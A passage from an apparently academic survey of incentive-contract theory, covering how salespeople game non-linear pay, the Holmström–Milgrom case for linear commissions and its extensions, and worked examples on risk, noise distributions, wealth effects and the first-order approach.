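Real salespeople can also move sales from one month to another. Holmström describes one who is far below target near the end of the month and holds back orders to get a head start on the next bonus. A salesperson who has already met the target may do the same. Holmström says such gaming is common and cites, among others, Paul Oyer's 1998 study of how fiscal year ends and non-linear incentive contracts affect the seasonal pattern of business.

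Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured the cost of the practice at a leading seller of business software. The company's commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter, so salespeople could earn more by bunching deals in the same quarter. They agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

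Sales managers respond to quotas too. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2015) used data from 244 firms to study managers who were close to a quota of their own. These managers have a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and to lower those salespeople's quotas. He estimated that this motive explained 13 to 15 per cent of decisions to keep poor performers and a similar share of changes to their quotas.

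Changing when a bonus is paid does not solve the problem and may make it worse. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports an experiment at 294 car dealerships in which some dealers received their sales bonuses in advance and had to repay them if they missed their targets. The estimates are somewhat imprecise but suggest that paying in advance did considerable harm. The researchers show that stronger incentives for gaming can produce such an effect.

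These studies show that salespeople and managers exploit non-linear pay, but they do not show that employers would do better with a constant commission. Larkin's figure, for example, measures the cost of distorted prices and does not account for any extra effort that the rising commission rate may have encouraged.

Agents can also undo a non-linear contract by trading with each other. Stole gives the example of sharecroppers who can trade output before reporting it. If the contract paid more per unit for large harvests, they could pool their crops under one name, and if it paid less per unit, they could divide them evenly. With many such agents, only linear pay would leave them nothing to gain from these trades.

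### From counting sales to sharing profit

If a period can have more than two results, the contract in the 1987 proof sets a separate payment for each result. Total pay is then linear in the number of times each result occurs (Holmstrom and Milgrom call these numbers "accounts"), but it need not be linear in profit. Suppose a small sale brings a profit of 1 and pays the agent 0.2, while a large sale brings a profit of 2.5 and pays him 1. His pay is linear in the numbers of small and large sales but not in profit, because he earns 20 per cent of the profit on small sales and 40 per cent on large ones.

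In a continuous-time model, Holmström and Milgrom obtained a contract linear in profit by assuming that the principal sees total profit but not the separate accounts. The agent then produces any given total in the way that costs him least, so his marginal cost of raising profit is the same in every account. The commission on each account must equal this marginal cost, so a single commission rate on total profit is enough.

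Hellwig and Schmidt (2002), in *Discrete–Time Approximations of the Holmström–Milgrom Brownian–Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, asked whether this result also holds approximately when time is divided into short periods. Their 2001 working paper explains the difficulty. A principal who sees total profit after every period can subtract the previous total to find that period's result. She can then pay for small and large sales separately, however short the periods are. Sometimes she can do this from the final total alone. For example, over three periods with the two kinds of sale above, each possible total corresponds to exactly one combination of small and large sales.

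Hellwig and Schmidt therefore assumed that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can secretly destroy some of the profit. An agent with three small sales has made a profit of 3 and would earn 0.6. By destroying 0.5, he could pass off his results as one large sale and earn 1. To prevent this, the principal must offer pay that never falls as total profit rises. With many short periods, she then has little scope to reward different results at different rates. They proved that a linear contract brings her profit as close to the maximum as desired if the periods are short enough.

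Hellwig and Schmidt also pointed out that the 1987 paper's explanation doesn't match its mathematics. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that rules for a rich environment have to work in many circumstances and so cannot be complicated. But the agent does not manipulate any information in the 1987 discrete-time model, or in the continuous-time version where the principal sees every account. Linearity there comes from constant risk aversion and from facing the same problem in every period. The common explanation, that simple contracts are hard to game, better fits Hellwig and Schmidt's own result, in which the agent can destroy profit.

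### How far the result extends

Later work made the continuous-time argument more rigorous and general. Holmström and Milgrom had shown that a contract must have the form given above to make the agent choose the desired effort. In 1993, Heinz Schättler and Jaeyoung Sung proved, in a more general model, that any contract of this form will do so if the effort cost is convex. In 1995, Sung showed that linear pay remains optimal when the agent also controls the variance of output.

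Müller (1997), in *The first-best sharing rule...*, showed that if the principal also has constant risk aversion, the two parties share output linearly even in the first best, where effort is observable. If they are equally risk averse, for example, each takes half of the risk. Hidden effort changes the agent's share, but the contract remains linear.

The 1987 model assumes that today's luck has no effect on tomorrow's output, which is a poor description of many industries. Abi Jaber and Villeneuve (2022), in *Gaussian Agency problems with memory and Linear Contracts*, replaced Brownian motion with a large family of normally distributed processes in which past shocks can fade, persist or build up. Energy and mining output, for instance, often returns to a long-run average. With one task and quadratic costs, the best contract is still linear in final output. If rP is the principal's risk aversion,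 the commission is

α = (rP + 1/c)/(r + rP + 1/c)

The optimal effort is no longer constant. If the effect of a shock fades at rate λ, the effect of effort does too, so early work contributes less to final output than later work. With λ = 1 and a contract lasting one unit of time, the agent's initial effort is 37 per cent of his final effort. Even so, the principal would gain nothing from observing output before the end.

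The commission also does not depend on how noisy output is. This seems to contradict the one-task formula, but the model represents effort so that anything that magnifies the noise magnifies the effect of effort by the same factor. The agent is therefore more productive when output is noisier, and the two effects cancel out.

With several tasks, linear pay based on total profit is generally worse than the best contract that uses each task's results separately. Abi Jaber and Villeneuve prove that the two are equally good if the effort cost is radial, meaning that the cost matrix K is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all tasks are equally costly and do not interact. The loss from using only total profit is small if costs are nearly radial, and their upper bound on this loss shrinks as the contract gets shorter.

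A simple case suggests that the loss from basing pay only on total profit can be modest. Suppose profit is the sum of the agent's efforts in two tasks, plus independent noise of variance 1 in each. The agent has risk aversion r = 1, and the principal is risk neutral. The marginal cost of effort rises at a rate of 1 in the first task and 2 in the second. A principal who sees both results pays commissions of 0.50 and 0.33, for a surplus of 0.333. With a single commission on total profit, the best rate is 0.43 and the surplus is 0.321, about 4 per cent less. Since the noise here is ordinary Brownian motion, the 1987 result still applies to a principal who sees only total profit, so she could not improve on the linear contract.

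*A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, by Edmans and Gabaix, attributes the 1987 result to four assumptions combined: exponential utility, a monetary cost of effort, normal noise and continuous time. Edmans and Gabaix developed a framework that requires none of them. In other arguments for linear pay, the principal does not know what the agent can do and chooses the contract that guarantees her the most in the worst case.

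Dropping exponential utility changes the long-run contract most visibly. In *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov 2007, published in a journal in 2008), the agent is paid continuously for as long as the relationship lasts, and he becomes more expensive to motivate as his income rises. The contract tracks his continuation value, which is the total utility he can expect in the future. Good results raise this value and bad results lower it, and he works because his effort affects it.

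Sannikov's contract is approximately linear in output over a short interval, as in the 1987 model, but not over a career. If the agent does very well, he eventually becomes so well off that paying him to work costs more than his work is worth, and the principal retires him on a constant income. If he does very badly, his continuation value falls to its lower limit, where the principal can no longer threaten him with anything worse, and he also stops working. An agent with a good outside offer would quit before reaching that point. Hernández-Santibáñez (2022), in *Principal-Multiagents problem under equivalent changes of measure*, notes that Dylan Possamaï and Nizar Touzi have since found gaps in Sannikov's proof. In their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended their own model mainly for pay over short periods.

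## How the closed forms break when an assumption is dropped

Even with linear pay, the explicit formula for the best commission needs several assumptions, each of which simplifies a different step. Quadratic cost makes the agent's effort rise linearly with the commission. Normal noise makes the risk premium proportional to the variance of his pay. Exponential utility and a monetary cost of effort make the best commission independent of the fixed wage, and an interior solution lets the principal describe the agent's behaviour with an equation. Dropping one of these assumptions may remove only the explicit formula, but some changes also reverse predictions about when commissions should be high.

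### Costs that are not quadratic

Let C(e) be any increasing and convex effort cost, and let a unit of effort be worth 1. The agent still works until his marginal cost equals his commission, α = C′(e), so the total surplus is

S = e − C(e) − ½rσ²C′(e)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

α = 1/(1 + rσ²C″(e))

Since C″ depends on e, which depends on α, the commission is now on both sides of the equation.

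Suppose C = e³/3 and rσ² = 1. The marginal cost is e², so the agent chooses e = √α, and C″ is 2√α. The equation becomes

α + 2α^(3/2) = 1

and trial and error gives α ≈ 0.43. Effort is 0.66 and the surplus is 0.47, or 70 per cent of the first-best surplus of 0.67. With quadratic costs this percentage would have been the same as the commission rate.

The agent also responds less to an increase in the commission when the commission is already high. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 units of effort, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.05. A cost function of this shape could explain why the Chinese factory workers who already earned piece rates barely responded to a further bonus.

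With several tasks, the matrix K depends on the whole effort vector, so the principal has to solve α = (I + rK(e)Σ)⁻¹p and α = C′(e) together, a system of 2n equations for n tasks. When tasks interact, the agent may no longer put exactly the first-best effort into a task that is measured without error.

A solution to these equations may not be the best contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is the best if the variance of the agent's pay is a convex function of his efforts. With quadratic costs, the commissions are proportional to effort and the variance is a quadratic function that is never negative, so it is convex. If B is also concave, the surplus has a single peak among contracts that keep the agent working on every task.

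If the cost of effort e on a single task is proportional to e^b, the variance of pay is proportional to e^(2b−2), which is convex only if b is at least 3/2. If the cost is proportional to e^(5/4), for example, the risk premium is proportional to the square root of effort, so the first small amount of effort adds the most to it.

With C = 0.8e^(5/4) and rσ² = 0.4, the equation has two solutions, α = 0.41 and α = 0.87. The first gives a loss of 0.015 and the second a surplus of 0.023. With rσ² = 0.5, the solutions are 0.50 and 0.81, and both give a loss, so a flat wage with no effort is better. The best commission drops from 0.83 to zero when rσ² reaches about 0.46.

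Risk still weakens incentives in these examples, and a short argument shows that this does not depend on the cost function. Let G be the benefit minus the effort cost under a contract and V the variance of pay, so that the surplus is G − ½rV. Suppose contract 1 is best for an agent with risk aversion r1, and contract 2 for an agent with a higher risk aversion r2. Then

G1 − ½r1V1 ≥ G2 − ½r1V2 and G2 − ½r2V2 ≥ G1 − ½r2V1

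Adding the two inequalities gives (r2 − r1)(V1 − V2) ≥ 0, so the more risk-averse agent cannot have the more variable pay. With one task, V is α²σ², so he cannot have the higher commission either. The argument requires the risk premium to be ½rV, but it does not require a concave surplus or an interior solution.

The prediction that pay becomes less sensitive to performance as risk increases also depends on linear pay. Hemmer (2022), in *Optimal "Pay-Performance-Sensitivity" in the presence of Exogenous Risk*, gives an example with non-linear pay in which this sensitivity first rises and then falls as risk increases.

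### Noise that is not normal

For an agent with exponential utility, the exact risk premium under any noise with mean zero is

(1/r) log E[exp(−rαε)]

*Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (2026) uses the same expression for the risk premium. The premium equals ½rα²σ² when the noise is normal. For other distributions, that is the first term of a series whose later terms depend on skewness and the thickness of the tails.

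The Laplace distribution is symmetric like the normal but has a sharper peak and fatter tails. With variance σ², the premium is

−(1/r) log(1 − r²α²σ²/2)

The table compares the two premiums for r = σ² = 1.

| Commission α | Premium, normal noise | Premium, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 1.86 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | 3.91 |
| 1.42 | 1.01 | infinite |

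The premium becomes infinite once α reaches √2/(rσ), about 1.41 here. Under Laplace noise, the probability of a shortfall of y falls in proportion to exp(−√2y/σ), while the agent's loss of utility from it grows in proportion to exp(rαy). From that value of α upward, the loss grows at least as fast as the probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite and no fixed wage is high enough to persuade him to take the contract. Under normal noise the premium stays finite, because the tails of the distribution shrink faster than any exponential function grows.

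The best commission now solves

1 − α = rcσ²α/(1 − r²σ²α²/2)

For r = c = σ² = 1, the best commission under Laplace noise is 0.47, close to the 0.50 for normal noise. The difference is much larger when effort is very valuable. If a unit of effort is worth 10 to the principal, the normal formula gives a commission of 5, but the best commission under Laplace noise is only 1.30, because it has to stay below 1.41.

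Student's t distribution has even fatter tails. With noise of this kind, the risk premium is infinite for any commission above zero, so the optimal contract in the model is a fixed wage. This result is a stronger reason to doubt exponential utility for very large losses than to pay fixed wages, since real losses are limited and people do not treat them as infinitely bad.

Skewness can do more damage to the model's predictions than fat tails. Suppose the noise is

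ε = W + b(W² − 1)

where W is a standard normal shock. If b is positive, the agent occasionally has very good luck, and if it is negative, he occasionally has very bad luck. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* derives the exact premium for a risk of this form, which is finite only if 1 + 2rαb is positive. With r = c = 1, the best commissions are as follows.

| Noise | Variance | Best commission |
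|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Normal | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Occasional very good luck, b = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Occasional very bad luck, b = −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 |

The last three rows have the same variance, yet one commission is nearly twice as high as another. The job with occasional good luck has 50 per cent more variance than the first job, but also a higher commission. Ranking these jobs by variance would therefore show no clear relationship between risk and incentives. Scaling up any one kind of noise still lowers the commission, so the prediction holds for jobs whose noise differs only in scale.

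In many other models, the principal has to find the contract numerically. Galanti and colleagues tested their solver on models with logistic and Poisson performance measures and non-linear pay. The solver usually came close to the best payoffs, but its contracts often differed from those found by a grid search, because several contracts gave the same payoffs. In such a model, one could not infer the agent's preferences from the contract alone.

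### When the fixed wage matters

Under exponential utility, a sure payment does not change the agent's attitude to risk. The monetary cost of effort has a separate role, which the general condition for his choice of effort makes clear. If his utility is u(m), where m is pay minus effort cost, the condition given by Edmans and Gabaix becomes, for linear pay,

E[u′(m)(α − C′(e))] = 0

The term α − C′(e) is not random and u′ is positive, so α = C′(e) for any utility function. The fixed wage therefore has no effect on effort if the principal holds the commission constant. But it does affect the risk premium, which affects the best commission and therefore effort.

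Take an agent with logarithmic utility, who becomes less risk averse as he gets richer. Log utility is not defined for negative wealth, which rules out normal noise, so let ε be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Write M for the agent's own wealth plus his reservation payoff. The contract must give him a certainty equivalent of M. If A is his average wealth under the contract, net of effort cost, his certainty equivalent is √(A² − α²). Setting this equal to M gives a risk premium of

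√(M² + α²) − M

and, with c = 1, the best commission solves

1 − α = α/√(M² + α²)

The optimal commission α is 0.16 for M = 0.1, 0.53 for M = 1 and 0.91 for M = 10. If an agent with M = 1 gets an outside offer that is better by 0.2, his commission rises to 0.57. In the original model, only his fixed wage would rise. The principal can no longer choose α first and divide the surplus afterwards, because the division affects how large the surplus is.

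If effort is a separate loss of utility, u(w) − C(e), the agent's condition is

αE[u′(w)] = C′(e)

and the fixed wage affects effort directly. With log utility, C = e²/2, a commission of 0.5 and no noise, effort is 1 when the fixed wage is zero and 0.41 when it is 1. The commission buys less effort from an agent who already has money. The same happens with exponential utility if effort is a separate loss of utility, so constant risk aversion is not enough by itself to remove β.

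These two ways of including effort lead to opposite conclusions about whether the principal prefers a richer or a poorer agent. In the example with a monetary cost, her profit rises from 0.26 to 0.45 as M goes from 1 to 10, because a richer agent needs less compensation for bearing risk. With a separate loss of utility, a richer agent also needs more money for the same effort. Thiele and Wambach (1999), in *Wealth effects in the principal agent model*, proved that this second effect dominates, so that the principal prefers a poorer agent, if absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, is less than three times absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′. Log utility satisfies this condition because its prudence is twice its risk aversion. Chade and Vera de Serio (2014), in *Wealth effects and agency costs*, showed that the condition is also necessary for the principal to prefer a poorer agent for every set of actions,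 output distribution and effort cost.

Even a small departure from exponential utility removes the explicit solution. If utility is a weighted sum of two exponentials with different values of r, a sure payment multiplies each term by a different factor, so attitudes to risk depend on wealth. *DeepPAAC* (2025) solves the continuous-time Holmström–Milgrom model explicitly when both parties have exponential utility, and the agent's effort in that solution is constant. For a weighted sum of exponentials, it has to estimate effort numerically as a function of time and the state of the process.

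### An agent who chooses how much risk to take

The formula treats σ² as a fact about the job, but a manager can often choose between safe and risky projects. Szalay and Yokeeswaran (2014), in *Managerial Incentive Problems and Return Distributions*, keep linear pay, normal noise and constant risk aversion, and let the agent choose both his effort e and the standard deviation s of profit, up to some maximum. Expected profit μ(e, s) increases with both. If a unit of effort costs c, the agent's conditions are

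αμe = c and μs = rαs

where μe and μs are the slopes of expected profit with respect to effort and risk. According to the second condition, he stops adding risk when the extra expected profit no longer covers the increase in his risk premium. A higher commission, with effort unchanged, makes him more cautious.

Suppose μ = √(es), c = 0.25 and s cannot exceed 1. If the limit on s does not bind, the agent's risk premium is αμ/4 and his effort cost is αμ/2, so the surplus is μ(1 − ¾α). The agent chooses effort e and risk s such that μ = 2α/r. The surplus is therefore proportional to α(1 − ¾α)/r, and the best commission α is 2/3 regardless of his risk aversion r.

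| Risk aversion r | Commission α | Standard deviation of profit, s | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Doubling r from 1 to 2 does not change the commission, because the more cautious agent halves the risk. The agent with r = 0.5 would like to take more risk than the maximum allows, so s is effectively fixed for him. The usual trade-off then applies, and raising the maximum would lower his commission.

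A researcher who compared these three managers would find that the one with the riskiest projects and the highest profit also had the highest commission. Szalay and Yokeeswaran show that a positive relationship between risk and commission is the normal outcome in their model if more risk-averse managers also tend to have higher effort costs. They warn that an ordinary regression of one on the other would underestimate the relationship. In their model, α is exactly independent of r because of the functional form they chose for μ. Their principal also wants more risk than the agent does, so the model does not suit banks, where the usual concern is that managers take too much risk.

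Guo and Ou-Yang (2006), in *Incentives and performance in the presence of wealth effects and endogenous risk*, add wealth effects and find that the standard prediction that stronger incentives improve performance can also fail.

When the agent controls the volatility of output, the principal may also want to pay for more than output. If she observes output continuously, she can add up its squared changes to get its quadratic variation, a measure of how much it has fluctuated, but she still cannot tell which risks the agent took. *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management* (2014) finds that, with constant risk aversion, the best contract is linear in output, its quadratic variation and how it moved together with any sources of risk the parties can contract on. In a numerical example, leaving out the quadratic variation causes a significant loss. *A new approach to principal-agent problems with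 volatility control* (2024) describes problems in which the agent controls volatility as notoriously harder than those in which he affects only average output.

### Corners and the fixed cost of an incentive

An agent cannot do a negative amount of work, so if he leaves a task undone, its commission need not equal its marginal cost. It can be anything up to the marginal cost of starting the task.

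With one task, this matters if C′(0) is positive. To obtain any effort at all, the principal must pay a commission above C′(0), so the risk premium is at least

½r[C′(0)]²σ²

This minimum premium is the fixed cost that made a flat wage best in the earlier example with a marginal cost of 0.3 + e. Suppose the marginal cost is k + e, again with r = σ² = 1. The formula gives a commission of 0.5 for every k, because it includes the slope of the marginal cost but not k. The surplus at that commission is (1 − 2k)²/4 − k²/2, which becomes negative when k exceeds about 0.29, so the best commission then drops from 0.5 to zero.

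With two tasks, a fixed cost can arise even if the first bit of effort costs an idle agent nothing. In the earlier example, the salesperson has an exact measure of sales and a noisy measure of reputation, with p = (1, 1), r = 1 and K12 = 0.5. If he already puts e1 units of effort into selling, the marginal cost of starting on reputation is 0.5e1, and he does none unless the commission on reputation exceeds this. Getting him to start therefore adds a risk premium of at least ½σ2²(0.5e1)², a fixed cost that rises with his selling effort. It would disappear if the tasks were complements, because selling would then push the marginal cost of starting on reputation below zero.

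The principal can avoid the cost by giving up on reputation. With α = (1, 0), the agent does one unit of selling and nothing else. The benefit is 1, the effort cost is 0.5 and there is no risk, so the surplus is 0.5. The interior formula gives

α2 = 1/(1 + σ2²), e2 = (2 − σ2²)/(3(1 + σ2²)) and S = (4 + σ2²)/(6(1 + σ2²))

Effort on reputation stays positive until σ2² reaches 2, but the surplus has already fallen to 0.5 when σ2² is 0.5. For larger values of σ2², the formula still gives a contract under which the agent does both tasks, but the principal does better if the agent only sells.

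| Total surplus | σ2² = 0.25 | σ2² = 0.5 | σ2² = 1 | σ2² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| Selling only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Reputation only | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Neither task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quadratic costs therefore ensure only that the formula gives the best contract among those under which the agent works on every task. A contract that drops a task may be better. A principal who checked only that the formula gave positive efforts would choose the wrong contract for any σ2² between 0.5 and 2.

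The prediction that more risk lowers commissions also fails here. As the feedback on reputation becomes noisier, the commission on sales falls to 0.83 at σ2² = 0.5, then jumps to 1, because the agent no longer puts any effort into reputation that a higher sales commission could draw away. The variance of his pay drops to zero at the same point, so the added risk still makes his pay less variable, even though it raises one of his commissions.

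To be sure of finding the best contract, the principal can apply the formula to every set of tasks she might want done, check that the agent would leave the other tasks alone, and compare the results. With n tasks there are up to 2ⁿ sets, which is 4 for two tasks, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. She can decide on each task separately if the tasks have independent costs and benefits and uncorrelated errors, but in general there may be no such shortcut. Galanti and colleagues cite work on a related problem in which the agent chooses a combination of actions. Because there are so many combinations, computer scientists have looked for approximate answers and proved that some versions are hard to solve.

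A corner can also help the principal. The agent's condition is an inequality there, so she can choose among many commissions that lead to the same effort. Suppose task 2 is worthless to her, K is the identity matrix, r = 1, and the two errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If negative effort were possible, the interior formula would give commissions of 0.60 and −0.24 and a surplus of 0.30. Since effort on task 2 cannot fall below zero, she can set its commission at −0.59 and use the second measure to offset luck in the first. The commission on task 1 then rises to 0.74 and the surplus to 0.37. This does not work if the agent can lower the second measure at no cost.

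Hellwig (2001), in *The Role of Boundary Solutions in Principal-Agent Problems...*, questions part of the 1987 paper. If the agent's cost depends only on the average return, many actions cost him the same, and the principal prefers the one with the lowest risk premium. That action lies on the boundary of the set he can choose from, and she can typically get him to choose it at a lower risk premium than a linear contract would require. Hellwig (2007), in *The role of boundary solutions in principal-agent problems of the Holmstrom-Milgrom type*, extends the 1987 analysis to such actions.

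The home contractor who neglects all unmeasured work as soon as he earns a commission for punctuality is also at a corner. To prove that he should receive a fixed wage, Holmstrom and Milgrom compare corners directly instead of using the formula. Their proof holds for any noise distribution and any degree of risk aversion, so a homeowner whose case meets its assumptions can apply the result without knowing r or σ².

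## Optimal contracts when pay need not be linear

Suppose the principal can choose any payment w(x) for each possible result x. The agent chooses his effort e once, before he sees any results. His utility is u(w) − c(e), so effort lowers his utility by an amount that doesn't depend on his pay, as in most of the literature on this problem. The principal is risk neutral and looks for the payment rule that induces the effort she wants at the lowest expected cost.

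### The general condition

Let f(x|e) be the probability density of the result x at effort e, and fe(x|e) the rate at which this density changes with effort. Raising the agent's utility slightly at one particular x costs the principal 1/u′(w(x)) in money per unit of utility. She pays this only if x occurs, so the expected cost per unit is f(x|e)/u′(w(x)).

The increase helps her in two ways. It raises the agent's expected utility by f(x|e), which makes the contract easier to accept. It also raises his reward for a little more effort by fe(x|e), because effort makes x more likely (if fe is negative, his incentive becomes weaker). Write λ for the money value to her of a unit of the first effect and μ for that of the second. At the best contract, the cost equals the combined benefit for every x. Dividing by f(x|e) gives

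1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μs(x), where s(x) = fe(x|e)/f(x|e)

The function s is the score, the relative change in the likelihood of x per unit of extra effort. For normal noise it is (x − e)/σ². With σ = 1, a result two units above average has a score of 2, so 0.01 more effort would make that result about 2 per cent more likely. The average score is always zero. If there are only two effort levels, 1 − f0/f1 replaces the score, as in the condition behind Mirrlees's rare, severe punishments.

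If μ were 0, the agent would get a constant wage. The second term pays him more than this for results that are evidence of effort and less for results that are evidence against it. Holmström compares the contract to statistical inference and finds this surprising, because the principal in the model already knows what effort her contract will produce and so has nothing to infer.

He applies the condition to burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the amount of damage. The score is then the same for every amount of damage, so the householder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest. A contract linear in the damage would expose the householder to risk without improving his incentive to take precautions.

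### Why the shape depends on details

The left-hand side of the condition, 1/u′(w), depends on the agent's utility, and the right-hand side depends on the noise. An agent with log utility, u = log w, receives w = z, where z = λ + μs(x). With u = 2√w, the agent receives z², and with exponential utility, u = −exp(−rw)/r, the agent receives (1/r) log z. If the score s(x) is linear in x, pay for the same job is therefore linear for the first agent, convex for the second and concave for the third.

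The table varies the noise instead and keeps logarithmic utility.

| Distribution of x | Score | Best pay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean e | (x − e)/σ² | A constant commission |
| Log-normal | (log x − e)/σ² | A commission rate that falls as x rises |
| Laplace with mean e | √2/σ above e, −√2/σ below it | A single bonus for exceeding e |
| Student's t with mean e | Rises near e, then falls back towards zero | Highest for moderately good results |

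In the last case, an extremely good result earns little more than an average one because, with such fat tails, it is nearly always due to luck. Holmström gives another case in which pay can fall as output rises. When the noise distribution has two peaks, higher output can be a sign of lower effort.

Getting the shape exactly right may not be worth much. Suppose x follows an exponential distribution with mean e, the agent's utility is 2√w − e²/2, his reservation utility is 2, and the principal values output highly enough to want an effort of 1. The score is x − 1. Participation requires 2λ = 2 + 0.5, so λ = 1.25, and the incentive constraint requires 2μ = 1, so μ = 0.5. The best contract is

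w(x) = (0.75 + 0.5x)²

The optimal contract pays 0.56 for an output of zero, 1.56 for an output of 1 and 5.06 for an output of 3. Its expected cost is 1.813, compared with 1.563 if effort were observable. The cheapest linear contract that induces the same effort looks quite different, paying about 0.27 + 1.56x. But its expected cost is 1.826, less than 1 per cent more, so the principal's profit is nearly the same.

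### Checking only small changes in effort

The derivation requires only that the agent cannot gain by working slightly more or slightly less than the principal wants. It does not rule out gains from larger changes in effort. Economists call this shortcut the first-order approach, because it replaces the agent's choice among all effort levels with the first-order condition for a maximum.

The check can mislead when the agent receives a bonus for reaching a quota. Suppose the noise is normal with σ = 0.25, effort e costs the agent e²/2, and he receives a bonus worth 0.627 units of utility if output exceeds 1. The table gives his expected utility.

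| Effort | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.000 | −0.111 | −0.189 | −0.187 | −0.194 |

The agent prefers an effort of 1 to 0.9 or 1.1, so it passes the check. But he would be better off making no effort at all. When effort is low, adding a little hardly changes his chance of reaching the quota.

The principal can prevent this by lowering the quota to 0.87 and raising the bonus to 0.72. An effort of 1 is again better for the agent than slightly more or less, and it is now also barely better than no effort.

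In 1985 William Rogerson gave a condition that rules out the problem. Each further unit of effort must reduce the probability of falling short of any given output by less than the unit before. Expected utility is then concave in effort for any pay that rises with output, so a peak found by checking small changes in effort is the highest one. Normally distributed noise violates the condition, because effort has increasing returns for an agent far below the quota. Ian Jewitt proposed a weaker condition in 1988, but it requires the utility of pay to be concave in output, which excludes contracts that pay nothing until output reaches some threshold.

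If the approach fails, the principal has to add a constraint that the agent must not prefer some distant effort level ê. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, found conditions under which one such constraint is enough. For a risk-neutral principal, and wherever pay is above its minimum, the contract then satisfies

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + δ[1 − f(x|ê)/f(x|e)]

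where δ plays the part of μ. Suppose the agent's tempting alternative to an effort of 1 is zero and the noise is normal with σ = 1. The term in brackets is 0.39 at an output of 1, 0.78 at 2 and 0.92 at 3, and it never reaches 1. Pay under logarithmic utility therefore levels off. Once output is high enough to make it very unlikely that the agent gave up, still higher output adds almost no evidence on that question. Ke and Ryan also prove that pay never falls as output rises, provided that the score rises with output and that output can take any value in an interval.

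### A floor on pay and a good outside offer

When noise is normal, the principal has no best contract unless pay has a floor, as with Mirrlees's punishments. Limited liability sets such a floor, and she pays the minimum wherever the condition would require less. But the floor creates a kink in the contract, and the agent may be tempted to give up and take the minimum.

The main theorem in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) states that, for any positive effort the principal wants, the first-order approach is valid if the agent's reservation utility is high enough. The most important assumption is that the score rises with output. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that output can take any real value and that the agent's utility of money has no upper limit.

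The quota example suggests why. Under the first bonus, the agent's utility from working was −0.187, less than he could get from no work and no pay. If he had an outside offer worth more than zero, he would reject that contract and accept only one that gave him more than zero for working. Giving up would still bring him almost nothing, as long as low output paid nothing. The proof instead uses the fact that as reservation utility rises, the output at which the contract starts to pay falls far enough that an agent who works is almost certain to be paid something. The kink then matters little, and the rising marginal cost of effort makes his expected utility concave in effort.

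In Azevedo and Wolff's main example, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and efforts are on the order of $100,000. The agent has initial wealth of $50,000 and logarithmic utility, and they express his outside option as a reservation wage. The first-order approach fails at a reservation wage of −$1,000, where the outside option is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000, but it is valid at every positive reservation wage they plot, up to $50,000. The theorem does not give the reservation wage above which the approach is valid, so the evidence that this threshold is usually near zero comes from examples like this one.

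When the approach is valid, the best contract in the example is

w(x) = max{0, λ + μ(x − e)/σ² − w0}

where w0 is the agent's initial wealth. He receives nothing up to a certain output and a constant commission on everything above it, like the holder of a stock option. Pay has this piecewise-linear form whenever utility is logarithmic and the score is a straight line, which also covers Poisson, binomial and gamma distributions. Marcus Opp found the same result independently. At a reservation wage of −$1,000, where the principal must also prevent the agent from giving up, the contract is visibly curved.

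Exponential utility makes linear pay optimal in the 1987 model, but in the one-shot model it makes pay above the threshold follow a logarithmic curve instead of a straight line. The two models differ in when the agent makes his choices and in how effort enters his utility. A one-shot model with logarithmic utility therefore does not justify the commission formula α* = 1/(1 + rcσ²), even though the commission rate is constant over some range in both.

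Azevedo and Wolff explain that the older literature was more pessimistic than their theorem because Rogerson, Jewitt and their successors wanted conditions under which the first-order approach works for every reservation utility. Any such conditions must exclude even the case of normally distributed output and logarithmic utility, because the approach fails there when the agent's reservation utility is low enough. Jewitt's conditions appear to cover that case, but they leave out limited liability, and without it the optimal contract they describe does not exist.

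The assumption about the score is essential. In an example with very fat-tailed Student's t noise, the first-order approach fails at every reservation wage for which the principal makes a profit. For distributions with a lower limit, such as the exponential, the approach worked widely in the examples, but Azevedo and Wolff leave open whether the theorem holds. They also consider only one dimension of effort. They believe their methods could be adapted to several, but the result does not yet cover the teacher or the salesperson.

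### Why several tasks make the problem harder

With n tasks, the measure's density has a separate score for each effort, and the condition becomes

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ1s1(x) + ... + μnsn(x)

Here x stands for all the measures together. The agent can now depart from the principal's plan in any combination of directions, and checking each task separately is not enough. Suppose that changing his efforts by d1 and d2 changes his expected utility by

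−½d1² − ½d2² − 1.5d1d2

Changing either effort alone makes the agent worse off, but if he raises the first by 0.1 and cuts the second by 0.1, he gains 0.005. In the linear model, the condition K11K22 > K12² excludes such cases because pay is linear in effort and only the cost function is curved. A nonlinear payment rule adds curvature that the principal does not know until she has found the contract.

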